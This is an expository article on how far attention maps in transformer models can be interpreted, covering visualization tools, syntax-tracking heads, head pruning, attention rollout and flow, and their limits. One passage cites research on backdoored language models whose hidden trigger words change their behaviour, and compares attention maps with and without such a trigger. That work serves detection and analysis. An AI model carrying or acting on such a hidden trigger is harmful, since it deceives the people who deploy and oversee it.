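*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, a free program that draws attention maps for any text. It extends a tool that Llion Jones, a co-author of the 2017 paper, wrote for the original transformer. The head view prints the text in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right, with heavier lines for larger weights. The model view shows all the heads at once as thumbnails, with one row per layer. BERT-large has 24 layers of 16 heads, so its model view has 384 thumbnails. The neuron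 view breaks a single weight down into the entries of the query and key that produced it.

In his best-known example, Vig gave the small version of GPT-2 two prompts that differed only in a pronoun. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She", the model continued as if "she" were the nurse. After the same sentence with "He", it continued as if "he" were the doctor. In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". Vig suggested that this head was a possible source of gender bias. The map fits the two continuations, but he did not test whether altering the head would change them, so the head's role remained a hypothesis.

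The neuron view gave a firmer result about another GPT-2 head, whose attention fades with distance. Its queries were nearly the same for every word except the first, so its pattern hardly depends on the content of the text. Vig traced the fading to a few entries in the query and key vectors.

### Making a map

Anyone with a downloadable model can now make a map in about ten lines of Python. The example code on the *BertViz* page of PyPI, a repository of Python software, loads a model with an option that makes it return its attention weights. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and adds any special ones, and the model processes them once. For every layer, the output includes one table per head, with a row and a column for each token. The drawing function takes these tables and the list of input tokens, which it uses as labels in every layer regardless of what the hidden states at those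 positions contain.

BertViz leaves the user to choose which layer and head to display. The invented numbers below show how combining two heads changes the row for "chase" in "dogs chase cats".

| | dogs | chase | cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Head B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The average does not show that one head picks out the subject and the other the object, because two heads that both divided their attention equally between "dogs" and "cats" would give the same average. The maximum keeps the large weights, but they no longer sum to 1 and cannot be read as shares. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, also object that neither summary accounts for how much each head matters to the model.

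Which row to read depends on where the model produces its output. A BERT classifier computes its answer from the start token's final hidden state, so the natural choice is that token's row in the last layer. But this row may not single out any tokens. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, measured how widely the start token spreads its attention in the last layer of BERT-base, before any training for classification. The average entropy was 3.89 nats, the same as for equal attention to about 49 tokens.

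It is easy to read the wrong row of a decoder's attention map. Suppose a model is translating "The cat is sleeping because it is tired" into German and has written "Die Katze schläft, weil". It chooses the next word, "sie", at the position of "weil", so the row labelled "weil" shows the attention used to make that choice. The row labelled "sie" belongs to the next step, when the pronoun is already part of the input. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two positions throughout and leave out attention from the second, because by then the model has already chosen the word.

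Two smaller choices also affect what a map shows. The first is how to merge the pieces into which tokenizers split some words (about 8 per cent of the words in the data of Clark and colleagues). Clark and colleagues add up the attention that the pieces receive and average the attention that they give, so the attention from each word still sums to 1. The second is whether to leave out tokens that attract attention in almost any text. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found that on average 57 per cent of the attention in GPT-2 small goes to the first token, and they left that token out of their analysis. Leaving out a token and rescaling the other weights can mislead. If the first token has a weight of 0.90 and some other word 0.04, rescaling raises that word to 0.40, and a head that hardly attends to the rest of the text appears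 to focus on one word. When Vig and Belinkov rescaled weights to measure how widely heads spread their attention, they excluded positions that gave the first token more than 90 per cent.

### When there is no map to draw

Making an attention map requires the model's parameters, so outsiders cannot make one for a model that a company offers only as an online service. Even when a model can be downloaded, the software that runs it may not provide the attention weights. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, part of the documentation for a widely used library of open models, explains that the basic method, "eager", builds the full attention table in memory, which slows the model down. FlashAttention and similar methods fuse the steps and work through the table in small blocks inside the chip's fast memory, so they perform the same computation without ever storing the complete table.

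Users regularly run into trouble when extracting attention weights. In *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a user wanted to speed up Whisper, a speech-recognition model, but also needed the time at which each word was spoken. Getting those times seemed to require the attention weights, which the faster methods did not return. In another thread, *Why are Llama2 attention weights not lower triangular?*, a user entered "Cats chase dogs" and printed the map of the first head in Llama 2. The first token's attention weights were 0.35 for itself and 0.26 for the sixth token. Llama 2 is a decoder, in which the first token can attend only to itself, so the first row should have been a 1 followed by zeros. The printed table therefore could not represent the model's normal operation, although a heat map of it would have looked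 ordinary.

Running the model again with the basic method recovers the maps if the text is short. Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads, and for a text of 10,000 tokens each head's map has 100 million entries. At two bytes per entry, storing all the maps would take about a terabyte. Keeping only the row for one generated word reduces this to about 100 megabytes, which is one reason to choose the row first. BertViz is also meant for short inputs.

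In hybrid models such as Qwen3.5, no change of software recovers a full set of maps, because the linear layers never compute one.

### One output, or a head in general

Explaining a single output (a local explanation) needs different evidence from describing how a head behaves in general. For example, the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers hidden triggers that change how a model behaves, describes plots in which a language model attends strongly to certain tokens and weakly to the others, "implying that generated text is strongly dependent on these few tokens". It also compares maps with and without a trigger word. The model attends considerably to "dont" without the trigger, and to "ill" and the trigger itself when the trigger is present. This comparison is more informative than a single map because the trigger also changes the response. But the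 new word could have caused both changes, so the plots cannot establish that one caused the other.

Tools such as *AttentionViz* (2023) plot the queries and keys from many texts together to show how a head usually behaves. Researchers can test a description of a head's behaviour against labelled data, as several groups did with grammar in 2019.

### Heads that follow grammar

In linguistics, dependency relations link each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, such as an object to its verb. Clark and colleagues treated each of BERT-base's 144 heads as a classifier that needs no training. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction, then counted how often these predictions matched the relations that annotators had marked in newspaper text.

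Such a score means little without a baseline, because many relations have a typical distance. An English adjective usually stands just before its noun, so a head that always attends to the next word would find many nouns without tracking grammar. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with the best fixed-distance rule, such as "always choose the word two places to the left". Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) made the same comparison for BERT-large in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, and Voita and colleagues made it for the encoder of an English-to-Russian translation model. Each cell of the table gives the per cent accuracy of the best head, then that of the best fixed-distance rule. The texts and scoring rules differ, so only the two numbers within a cell are strictly comparable.

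| Relation | BERT-base (Clark) | BERT-large (Htut) | Translation encoder (Voita) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and verb | 86.8 / 40.0 | 86.4 / 40.5 | 78 / 41 |
| Article and noun | 94.3 / 51.7 | 96.3 / 56.7 | – |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 / 45.5 | 60.7 / 40.4 | 52 / 35 |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6 / 68.3 | 84.0 / 78.7 | 82 / 72 |
| Adverb and the word it modifies | 48.8 / 40.2 | 62.6 / 57.6 | 52 / 46 |

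For objects and articles, the best head is far more accurate than any fixed-distance rule, which is hard to explain unless the head has some sensitivity to grammar. For adjectives and adverbs, the lead is small. For the relation between the nouns of a compound, Clark and colleagues found that the best head scored 70.4 per cent and the rule 70.2, so without that comparison the head's high accuracy would have made it look specialised.

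Vig and Belinkov met the same problem in GPT-2 small. On 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, they computed what share of a head's attention connects words in a dependency relation:

alignment = Σ αᵢⱼ dep(i, j) / Σ αᵢⱼ

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j, and dep(i, j) is 1 if the two are in a dependency relation and 0 otherwise. The sums run over all pairs in all sentences. Alignment was highest in the middle layers, which agrees with other evidence on where transformers represent grammar. But the best-aligned head simply attended to the previous token, and its score of 0.42 matches the 42 per cent chance that neighbouring tokens in these sentences are in a dependency relation. Vig and Belinkov detected this by also measuring how much a head's weights vary from text to text. This head had the lowest variability of all, 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

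Some other patterns are harder to attribute to position. One head in a late layer gave nouns 43 per cent of its attention, compared with an average of 21 per cent. The five heads that attended most to articles and similar words were in the first four layers, and the five that attended most to proper names were in the last three.

No single head captures the grammar of a whole sentence. The best head in BERT-base found the correct grammatical partner for 34.5 per cent of words, compared with 26.3 per cent for always choosing the next word. Htut and colleagues built a complete tree for each sentence from a head's strongest attention weights. Even with the correct starting word supplied, these trees were only slightly better than trees that link each word to its neighbour. One reason for such failures, according to *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022), is that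 a large weight between two words may come from similar meaning or from both referring to the same thing, and the map does not distinguish these cases from grammar. The survey *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020) reports that one relation is often split across many heads, and that in other cases many heads share one function.

Clark and colleagues recovered much more by combining the heads. They trained a small classifier on all 144 maps, together with vectors for the words, and it found the right word 77 per cent of the time. The maps therefore contain a good deal of grammatical information, but this does not show that BERT uses it the way the classifier does.

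They also tested coreference, where two expressions refer to the same thing. For each expression, they checked whether a head attended most to an earlier mention of the same person or thing. One head in layer 5 was right 65 per cent of the time. Choosing the nearest mention was right 27 per cent of the time, matching the main word was right 52 per cent, and a hand-written set of rules was right 69 per cent. The result is impressive because nobody had trained BERT on this task, and it lends some support to the appendix picture of "its".

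Further training for a specific task hardly changed these patterns. Htut and colleagues compared BERT-large with versions trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical and whether one sentence follows from another, and the heads' overall accuracy barely changed. They report a gain for clauses that act as subjects, from 48.1 to 63.0 per cent, after training on inference. But all their percentages for this relation are multiples of 1/27, so the gain probably amounts to four cases. The grammatical patterns in a classifier's maps may therefore come mostly from its original training and explain little about how it classifies sentences.

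### Removing heads

A head's accuracy on grammatical relations shows where it attends, but not whether the model needs it. To investigate this, Voita and colleagues first used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score of the predicted word among the parts of the network that produced it. In each layer, a few heads received most of the relevance. Most of these heads attended to a neighbouring word or followed a grammatical relation, usually concentrating their attention on a single token. The exception was a head in the first layer that tended to attend to the rarest words in the sentence. It was by far the most important head in its layer, but its largest weights were low on average, so anyone choosing heads by the sharpness of their maps would have missed it.

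They then removed heads by multiplying the output of each head h by a gate gₕ, a number that is the same for every sentence. Starting from the trained model, they continued training with the objective

L = translation error + λ Σₕ (1 − P(gₕ = 0))

The sum is the expected number of open gates, so a larger λ leaves fewer heads open. The gates are random during training because a plain count of open gates has no useful gradient. Pruning the encoder from 48 heads to 10 lowered BLEU by 0.15 on news text, and pruning it to 4 lowered BLEU by 0.25 on film subtitles. The heads with recognisable roles were pruned last. With 17 heads left, the model still had every role that Voita and colleagues had identified.

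Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from trained models without any further training. When they removed each of the 96 encoder heads in a large English-to-French model in turn, only 8 removals changed BLEU by a statistically significant amount, and half of these improved it. The largest loss was 0.53, from a score of 36.05. They could also reduce any one layer of BERT-base to a single head without significantly lowering its accuracy on natural language inference. But the translation decoder also attends to the source text, and keeping only the best head in the last layer of this attention lowered BLEU by 13.56. This kind of attention, which Bahdanau and colleagues introduced, seems to be much less redundant than self-attention.

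Removing many heads at once was more harmful. Michel and colleagues ranked heads by how much weakening each one affected the model's error, then removed the lowest-ranked first. The translation model could lose about 20 per cent of its heads and BERT about 40 per cent before performance fell sharply. Voita and colleagues could remove 79 per cent of their encoder heads because the model kept learning as heads were removed, and they observed some roles moving to other heads. Their result shows how few heads a translation encoder can work with, but the tests by Michel and colleagues are a better guide to a head's role in the model as it stands.

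The surplus seems to be a general feature of attention layers. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds it in a simplified mathematical model where H heads must pick up F hidden features. Removing about H − F heads does little harm, so roughly one head per feature is enough. The spare heads in that model still produce maps, because softmax weights must sum to 1 and therefore fall on something, even if it is irrelevant. Readers cannot tell from a map alone that its head is spare.

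These experiments average over thousands of sentences, so they cannot rule out that a head matters for a particular output. Maka and colleagues point out that general scores such as BLEU are insensitive to words like pronouns, though such a word may be the only token in a sentence whose translation depends on context. A head could determine how those words are translated and still appear dispensable.

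### Strengthening a head's attention

Maka and colleagues tested this more directly, on words whose translation depends on an earlier sentence. For example, German has three words for "it", and the right one depends on the gender of the noun it refers to. The model assigns a probability to each of several versions of the German sentence that differ in one word, and is counted as correct if it gives the right version the highest probability. They studied four open language models, which were two sizes of EuroLLM (1.7 and 9 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. Across four target languages and several kinds of ambiguity, this gave 50 scenarios.

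Their intervention sets the share of attention that a head gives from one place in the text to another. To give m chosen tokens a total share C, it replaces their scores before the softmax with

s′ = log [ C / (m(1 − C)) × Σₖ exp(sₖ) ]

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. These keep their proportions. If a head gave 0.2 to the chosen token and 0.5 and 0.3 to two others, setting C to 0.99 leaves the others with 0.00625 and 0.00375. A rise in accuracy means that more attention to the chosen token helps. A fall is ambiguous, since the model may have needed the attention that the other tokens lost. Testing every head with every pair of places would take thousands of runs, so Maka and colleagues used gradients to select the most promising 3 per cent in most scenarios. They separately tested the 0.3 per cent with the highest average attention.

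Many heads that already attended strongly to a relation brought no gain when they attended to it more. Such heads might already have been giving it the right amount of attention, so Maka and colleagues took two of them in the smaller EuroLLM and varied C from 0.01 to 0.99. If the heads had been essential, accuracy should have dropped when their attention fell below its usual level, but it did not drop by more than the margin of error. One of these heads attends from the place where the model chooses the pronoun to the place just before the original English pronoun, a pattern that looks just like that of a translation head.

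Other heads did affect the result. With one preceding sentence as context, the smaller EuroLLM chose the right German pronoun 83.1 per cent of the time. Forcing one head to attend to the English pronoun raised this by 3.6 percentage points, and forcing another to attend to the German noun that the pronoun refers to raised it by 3.0. So average attention to a relevant word is a poor guide to which heads can influence the choice. Maka and colleagues suspect that the unresponsive heads have backups elsewhere in the model. If so, these heads may still carry the information, but changing one head at a time would not reveal it. For ambiguities of formality and word endings, none of the changes in accuracy were statistically significant.

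### Four assumptions

The grammatical studies can stand as descriptions of heads, but explaining a single output requires much more. Suppose BERT-base labels a review as positive, and a map from its last layer shows a large weight from the start token to "superb". Someone who concludes that BERT called the review positive because of "superb" is making four assumptions:

1. The position labelled "superb" still stands for that word after eleven layers of mixing.
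2. The large weight means that this position contributed a lot to the start token's new vector.
3. The output depends on these particular weights, and very different weights would have changed it.
4. The prediction needs the word "superb", and deleting it from the review would make the model less confident or change its answer.

Any of these assumptions can be false while others are true. For instance, the position might contribute a great deal, but the information it carries might come from the rest of the review. Or deleting "superb" might change the answer because the word acts through other heads or earlier layers. The map would then highlight the right word without showing how it affected the answer. The tests on recurrent classifiers already cast doubt on the same assumptions in networks with one attention layer.

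## Does a position in a deep layer still stand for its word?

The word labels on an attention map are accurate in the first layer, because the vector at each position depends only on the word there and its place in the text. From the second layer on, the heads attend to hidden states that already contain information from other words. A large weight on the column "superb" in layer 12 is therefore a weight on the vector that the first eleven layers produced at that position.

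### How the words mix

In the first layer of a model processing "dogs chase cats", the vector for "chase" takes in values from "dogs" and "cats". If "cats" attends to "chase" in the second layer, it also receives some information from "dogs", even if its own weight on "dogs" is close to zero. The number of these indirect routes grows very quickly with depth. In a text of 20 tokens, information from one word can reach a given position after layer 12 by 20¹¹ routes, or about 200 trillion, because it can be at any of the 20 positions after each of the first eleven layers.

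The residual connection counteracts the mixing by preserving each position's previous vector. How much information about a word remains at its position therefore depends on what the model has learned, and researchers have to measure it.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, did this for BERT-base on 408 texts from a paraphrase dataset, with 58 tokens on average. They took the derivative of each hidden state with respect to each input vector and turned the sizes of these derivatives into shares:

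cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

Here xᵢ is the input vector of token i and eⱼ is the hidden state at position j after some layer. The share is large if a slight change to xᵢ would change eⱼ much more than the same change to other tokens' input vectors would.

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
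| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

By the last layer, almost nine tenths of the measured influence on a typical position comes from other tokens. The position's own token still has much more than an equal share, which would be only 1.7 per cent among 58 tokens. Most of the remaining influence comes from close neighbours, although distant words matter more in the later layers. BERT's start token is an exception to this local pattern. The pattern makes a heat map less misleading, because the column "superb" probably stands for something like "a superb performance", which is at least the right part of the review. But "superb" would be a bad label if the neighbouring word were "hardly". These shares come from gradients, so they describe only the effect of slight changes.

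### Finding the word again

Brunner and colleagues also tested whether the original token can be identified from a deep hidden state. They trained a linear map to turn hidden states back into input vectors, then chose the token in the same text whose input vector was closest in angle. This method identified the right token for 93 per cent of last-layer hidden states. Since another token has more influence than the original at 30 per cent of positions, the original can be identified in at least 23 per cent of positions even though it is not the main contributor.

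The two results are compatible because a token can be identified from a vector it does not dominate. With only about 58 candidates, a small but distinctive trace is enough to pick out the right one. The input vectors also encode position, so the linear map may sometimes identify a token by its position rather than by its word. Brunner and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because earlier work had found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3. The trace also changes form in later layers. A linear map trained on the first layer identified fewer than 70 per cent of tokens in layers 11 and 12.

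BERT's training may help to explain the high figure. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of weaknesses in transformers, describes work by Voita and others showing that the training task affects what each layer retains. Models trained to fill in masked words, such as BERT, partly lose the identity of each token in the early layers and rebuild it in the last ones. In models trained to predict the next word, the hidden states gradually lose information about the past as they come to represent the next word.

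Even so, a decoder's hidden states determine its input exactly. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost never give the same final hidden state at their last token. For any two prompts, the distance between these states is a very smooth function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen parameters have zero probability of landing on it. The first case is ruled out if even one setting of the parameters separates the prompts, for example by making a head attend almost entirely to the first token where they differ. Nikolaou and colleagues also showed that ordinary training does not move the parameters onto the thin set, and they found no two prompts with the same state in billions of comparisons on six language models.

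They also recovered prompts in practice, working from left to right and trying tokens at each position until the computed hidden state matched the observed one. This method requires the hidden states of all positions in a layer. The text can in principle be recovered from the last state alone, but they gave no efficient way to do so. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a study of GPT-2, likewise describes a problem with a single correct answer that is hard to compute.

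The proof shows why being able to recover a word from a position's hidden state is a weak reason to label the position with that word. The last hidden state of a prompt determines every word in it, so if a position stood for any word that could be recovered from it, the last position would stand for the whole prompt. Interpreting an attention weight requires knowing which part of a position's content the head passes on and the later layers use, which the identification tests do not measure.

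### Maps that still look right after scrambling

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, tried to use attention to study how language models represent relations such as the one between "Labradoodle" and "dog", but gave up on the method after checking its assumptions. By the middle layers, the cosine similarity between a token's hidden state and its original vector had dropped substantially, and they concluded that the token's identity was lost. A drop in similarity alone doesn't establish this. Brunner and colleagues also saw hidden states drift away from the input vectors after layer 4, yet a linear map still identified most of the tokens.

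Their other test is more troubling for anyone who reads the maps. They shuffled the token vectors, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and the maps still looked linguistically structured. This part of the paper reports few figures and gives no measure of how structured a map is, so the result depends on the researchers' impression. It is still plausible, because a head that always attends to the previous token will do so whatever the words are. If maps of scrambled input also look sensible, looking sensible is very weak evidence that the labels are right.

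### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, accepted that the words mix and tried to trace the mixture back to the input. Their simpler method, attention rollout, starts by averaging the maps of all heads in a layer into one table W. If the layer did nothing except add the attended hidden states to the existing ones, it would turn the hidden states H into

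H + WH = (W + I)H

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It represents the residual connection. Each row of W + I sums to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve it to get shares again, and then multiply the tables of all L layers:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

R = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

Each row of R divides one top-layer position among the input words. Matrix multiplication computes each word's share by multiplying the shares along every route between the position and the word, then adding the results.

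The table illustrates the effect for a two-word text, "superb acting", in a two-layer model with invented weights. In each cell, the first number is the share for "superb" and the second is the share for "acting".

| Position being updated | W₁ | W₂ | A₁ | A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| acting | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.25, 0.75 |

Suppose the model takes its output from the position of "superb". The top-layer map gives that position a weight of 0.9 on "superb" and 0.1 on "acting". Rollout gives 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.585 for "superb" and 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.415 for "acting". The share of "acting" is about four times its weight in the raw map because the first layer had already mixed much of "acting" into the position of "superb".

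### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the same tables as a network of pipes. Each entry of A is the capacity of one pipe, and whatever flows into an intermediate position must flow out. A word's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the chosen top position.

A route can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity link. In the example, the route to "superb" through its own position has capacities of 0.95 and 0.6, so it carries 0.6. The route through "acting" has capacities of 0.05 and 0.3, so it carries 0.05, and the total for "superb" is 0.65. For "acting", the two routes carry 0.4 and 0.05, for a total of 0.45. The scores add up to more than 1 because the flow for each word is calculated separately, with the network's full capacity available each time. Rollout estimates how much of each word arrives, whereas flow gives the most that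 could arrive, so flow tends to spread importance over more words.

Flow also takes much more computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the text multiplies it by 16.

### How well the traced maps agree with other measures

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small encoder with six layers to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key", not "cabinets". The model was right 96 per cent of the time. They compared the attention of its start token with blank-out scores, which are leave-one-out scores calculated by replacing each token with an "unknown" marker. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two, averaged over 2,000 sentences. Like Kendall's τ, it compares two rankings.

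| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, where most people would look, tracing raises the correlation from 0.29 to about 0.7, which is strong evidence that mixing was distorting the raw map. But the raw map of the first layer, where the labels are still accurate, reaches 0.69 without tracing. In the comparison with gradients, rollout reaches 0.54 in the last layer and raw attention reaches 0.53 in the first, while flow does somewhat better at 0.61. For this model, rollout was hardly better than raw attention in the first layer, although a user would not have known in advance to look at that layer.

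The improvement almost disappeared in a pretrained model. Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, after further training to classify the sentiment of sentences. In the last layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. They used only 100 sentences, and gradients are an imperfect standard. Still, all three rankings were only weakly related to how sensitive the output was to each word. The verb task may have been unusually favourable, since the answer usually depends on one noun.

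Deletion tests on larger datasets do not favour rollout either. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) masked the highest-ranked tokens in each text, from 10 to 90 per cent in steps of 10, and averaged the drop in the predicted label's probability. This is a form of comprehensiveness, so higher is better. Their version of flow adds a small term that ensures a unique solution.

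| Dataset | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 |

Rollout did worse than the raw weights on every dataset except IMDB. Flow did better than the raw weights on those same datasets, but only by 0.015 to 0.051. So correcting for the mixing does not reliably improve attribution, because of what rollout and flow leave out.

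### What the tracing leaves out

Both methods assume that the residual connection supplies half of every hidden state. In a real model, its share depends on the length of the existing vector relative to what the heads add, and it varies across layers and positions. A different share can change the ranking. If it were 0.3 in the example, rollout would rank "acting" (0.56) above "superb" (0.44). Later methods include the value vectors in the tracing to estimate the real proportions.

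The calculation leaves out the feed-forward layers, which can amplify one part of a hidden state and suppress another, so a word with a large share of the hidden state may have little effect afterwards. Averaging the heads also gives equal weight to heads the model needs and heads that could be removed.

Rollout and flow also produce the same map whichever output they are used to explain. If a review praises the acting and complains about the plot, the words that favour "positive" differ from those that favour "negative", but the attention weights are the same for both labels. Mondal and Jagtap describe the same problem in image classifiers, where rollout may highlight both dogs in a picture although the class being explained fits only one of them.

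Decoders add a bias towards early tokens, as Abnar and Zuidema warned. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches its position stays there. Even if every token in a three-token text divides its attention equally among the tokens it can attend to, after 12 layers rollout attributes 0.94 of the last token's position to the first token, 0.05 to the second and 0.01 to the third. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions that each token can attend to. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) works out such a correction for flow. It requires that a token's score not depend on its place in the text when all the weights are equal.

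Rollout did badly in an early test on a generative model. In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) used GPT-J, a decoder with 6 billion parameters, to answer questions about paragraphs from SQuAD, a dataset in which people have marked the passage that contains each answer. Their own method weakens the attention to one token at a time in every layer and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. On average, 73.7 per cent of its total score fell on the marked passage, compared with 23.1 per cent for rollout. They had to adapt rollout by adding the answer to the prompt and using only the attention from the answer's tokens. At each of those positions the model has already received the answer token being explained, so this choice may explain part of the poor result. Agreement with marked passages also tests plausibility more than faithfulness. They ruled out attention flow for large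 language models because it takes too much computation.

### What rollout does describe

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, treat rollout as a description of how attention alone would spread information through the layers, not as an explanation of the output. They use the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows of a table. It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if some pair of rows has no overlap. In the "superb acting" example, it is 0.3 for A₁, 0.7 for A₂ and 0.21 for their product, so combining the layers makes the two positions more alike.

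They measured this in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, with one position per measurement. The coefficient for rollout averaged over the test data fell from 0.17 with three layers to 0.0008 with eleven and 0.0000015 with twenty, while prediction accuracy hardly changed. In the deeper models, therefore, every position had practically the same row. Rollout could still rank the measurements by overall share, but it no longer distinguished one position from another.

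Biccari and colleagues did not test text, and they caution that the mathematics alone does not guarantee such a fast decline. But every rollout multiplies tables in this way, so in a deep language model the start token's row might also differ little from a comma's. In the three-token decoder above, all the rows converge on the first token.

The common row was almost uniform in untrained models, while in trained ones some measurements had clearly larger shares, so it was not simply an artefact of the multiplication. On average, between half and about three quarters of the six measurements that rollout ranked highest were also in the top six of a gradient-based attribution method. But over all 72 measurements, the two rankings were almost unrelated. Biccari and colleagues conclude that rollout is neither a causal explanation nor a faithful attribution for the whole model.

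### Flow and Shapley values

Attention flow seemed to have a stronger foundation. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, connected it with a concept from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Let v(S) be the payoff that a group S would earn. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

The sum runs over all n! orders in which n players could join the group, and P is the set of players who joined before i. Each player receives the average of what they add. This is the only division that meets several fairness conditions, including that a player who never adds anything receives nothing and that two players who always add the same amount receive the same.

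Ethayarajh and Jurafsky define a game whose players are the positions of one layer. They compute the maximum flow once for the whole network, and a group's payoff is the total flow through its members. Removing a position therefore lowers the payoff by that position's flow, regardless of which others are in the group, so its Shapley value equals its flow. Because of this result, they recommend using attention flow alongside more traditional explanations.

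Metzger and colleagues objected that positions in the same layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network, so what one position contributes may depend on which others are present. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht added that the maximum flow often has more than one solution. Both problems occur in the "superb acting" example. The top position can send out a total of 1.0, and the split between "superb" and "acting" can fall anywhere from 0.65 and 0.35 to 0.55 and 0.45. If the flow is recomputed for each group, "superb" contributes 0.65 when it is added first and 0.55 when it is added second. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.60, and that of "acting" is 0.40. These values are unique, but a maximum-flow algorithm need not return them.

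Metzger and colleagues repaired the proof by computing a separate flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. They rightly call the result trivial, because any list of scores, including rollout scores or random numbers, consists of Shapley values if a group's payoff is the sum of its members' scores. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's unique flow relies on the same kind of payoff.

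A better proof would not make flow faithful, because the game never involves removing a word and running the model again. The fairness conditions apply to shares of the flow through attention weights, so they guarantee a score of zero to a position that adds no flow, but not to a word that has no effect on the prediction. In an encoder, every softmax weight is positive, so even such a word receives some flow.

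Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their result holds only for this payoff, which they say reflects the model's confidence but not whether its prediction is correct. However, the payoff cannot reflect confidence if the classifier predicts from one position. Each row of A sums to 1, so the total flow from that position is 1 whether the predicted class has a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

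## Does a large attention weight mean a large contribution?

An attention map shows a head's weights but not the value vectors that they multiply. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, brought out the missing factor by rearranging the formula for a head's output at position i:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here xⱼ is the hidden state at position j. The matrix W_V and the constant b_V turn it into a value vector, and W_O is the head's part of the matrix that joins the heads together. Because these steps are linear, applying W_O to each value vector before the head adds them up gives the same result. Position j therefore contributes the vector αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is the value vector after W_O is applied. The length (or norm) of this contribution is the weight times the length of f(xⱼ), so a weight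 of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes less (0.09) than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 (0.2).

### Separator tokens in BERT

The first sign that this matters in practice came from BERT, where Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token. Most of their texts had 128 tokens, including two separators, so evenly spread attention would have given the separators about 1.6 per cent. Earlier layers give more attention to the start token, and the last layers to full stops and commas.

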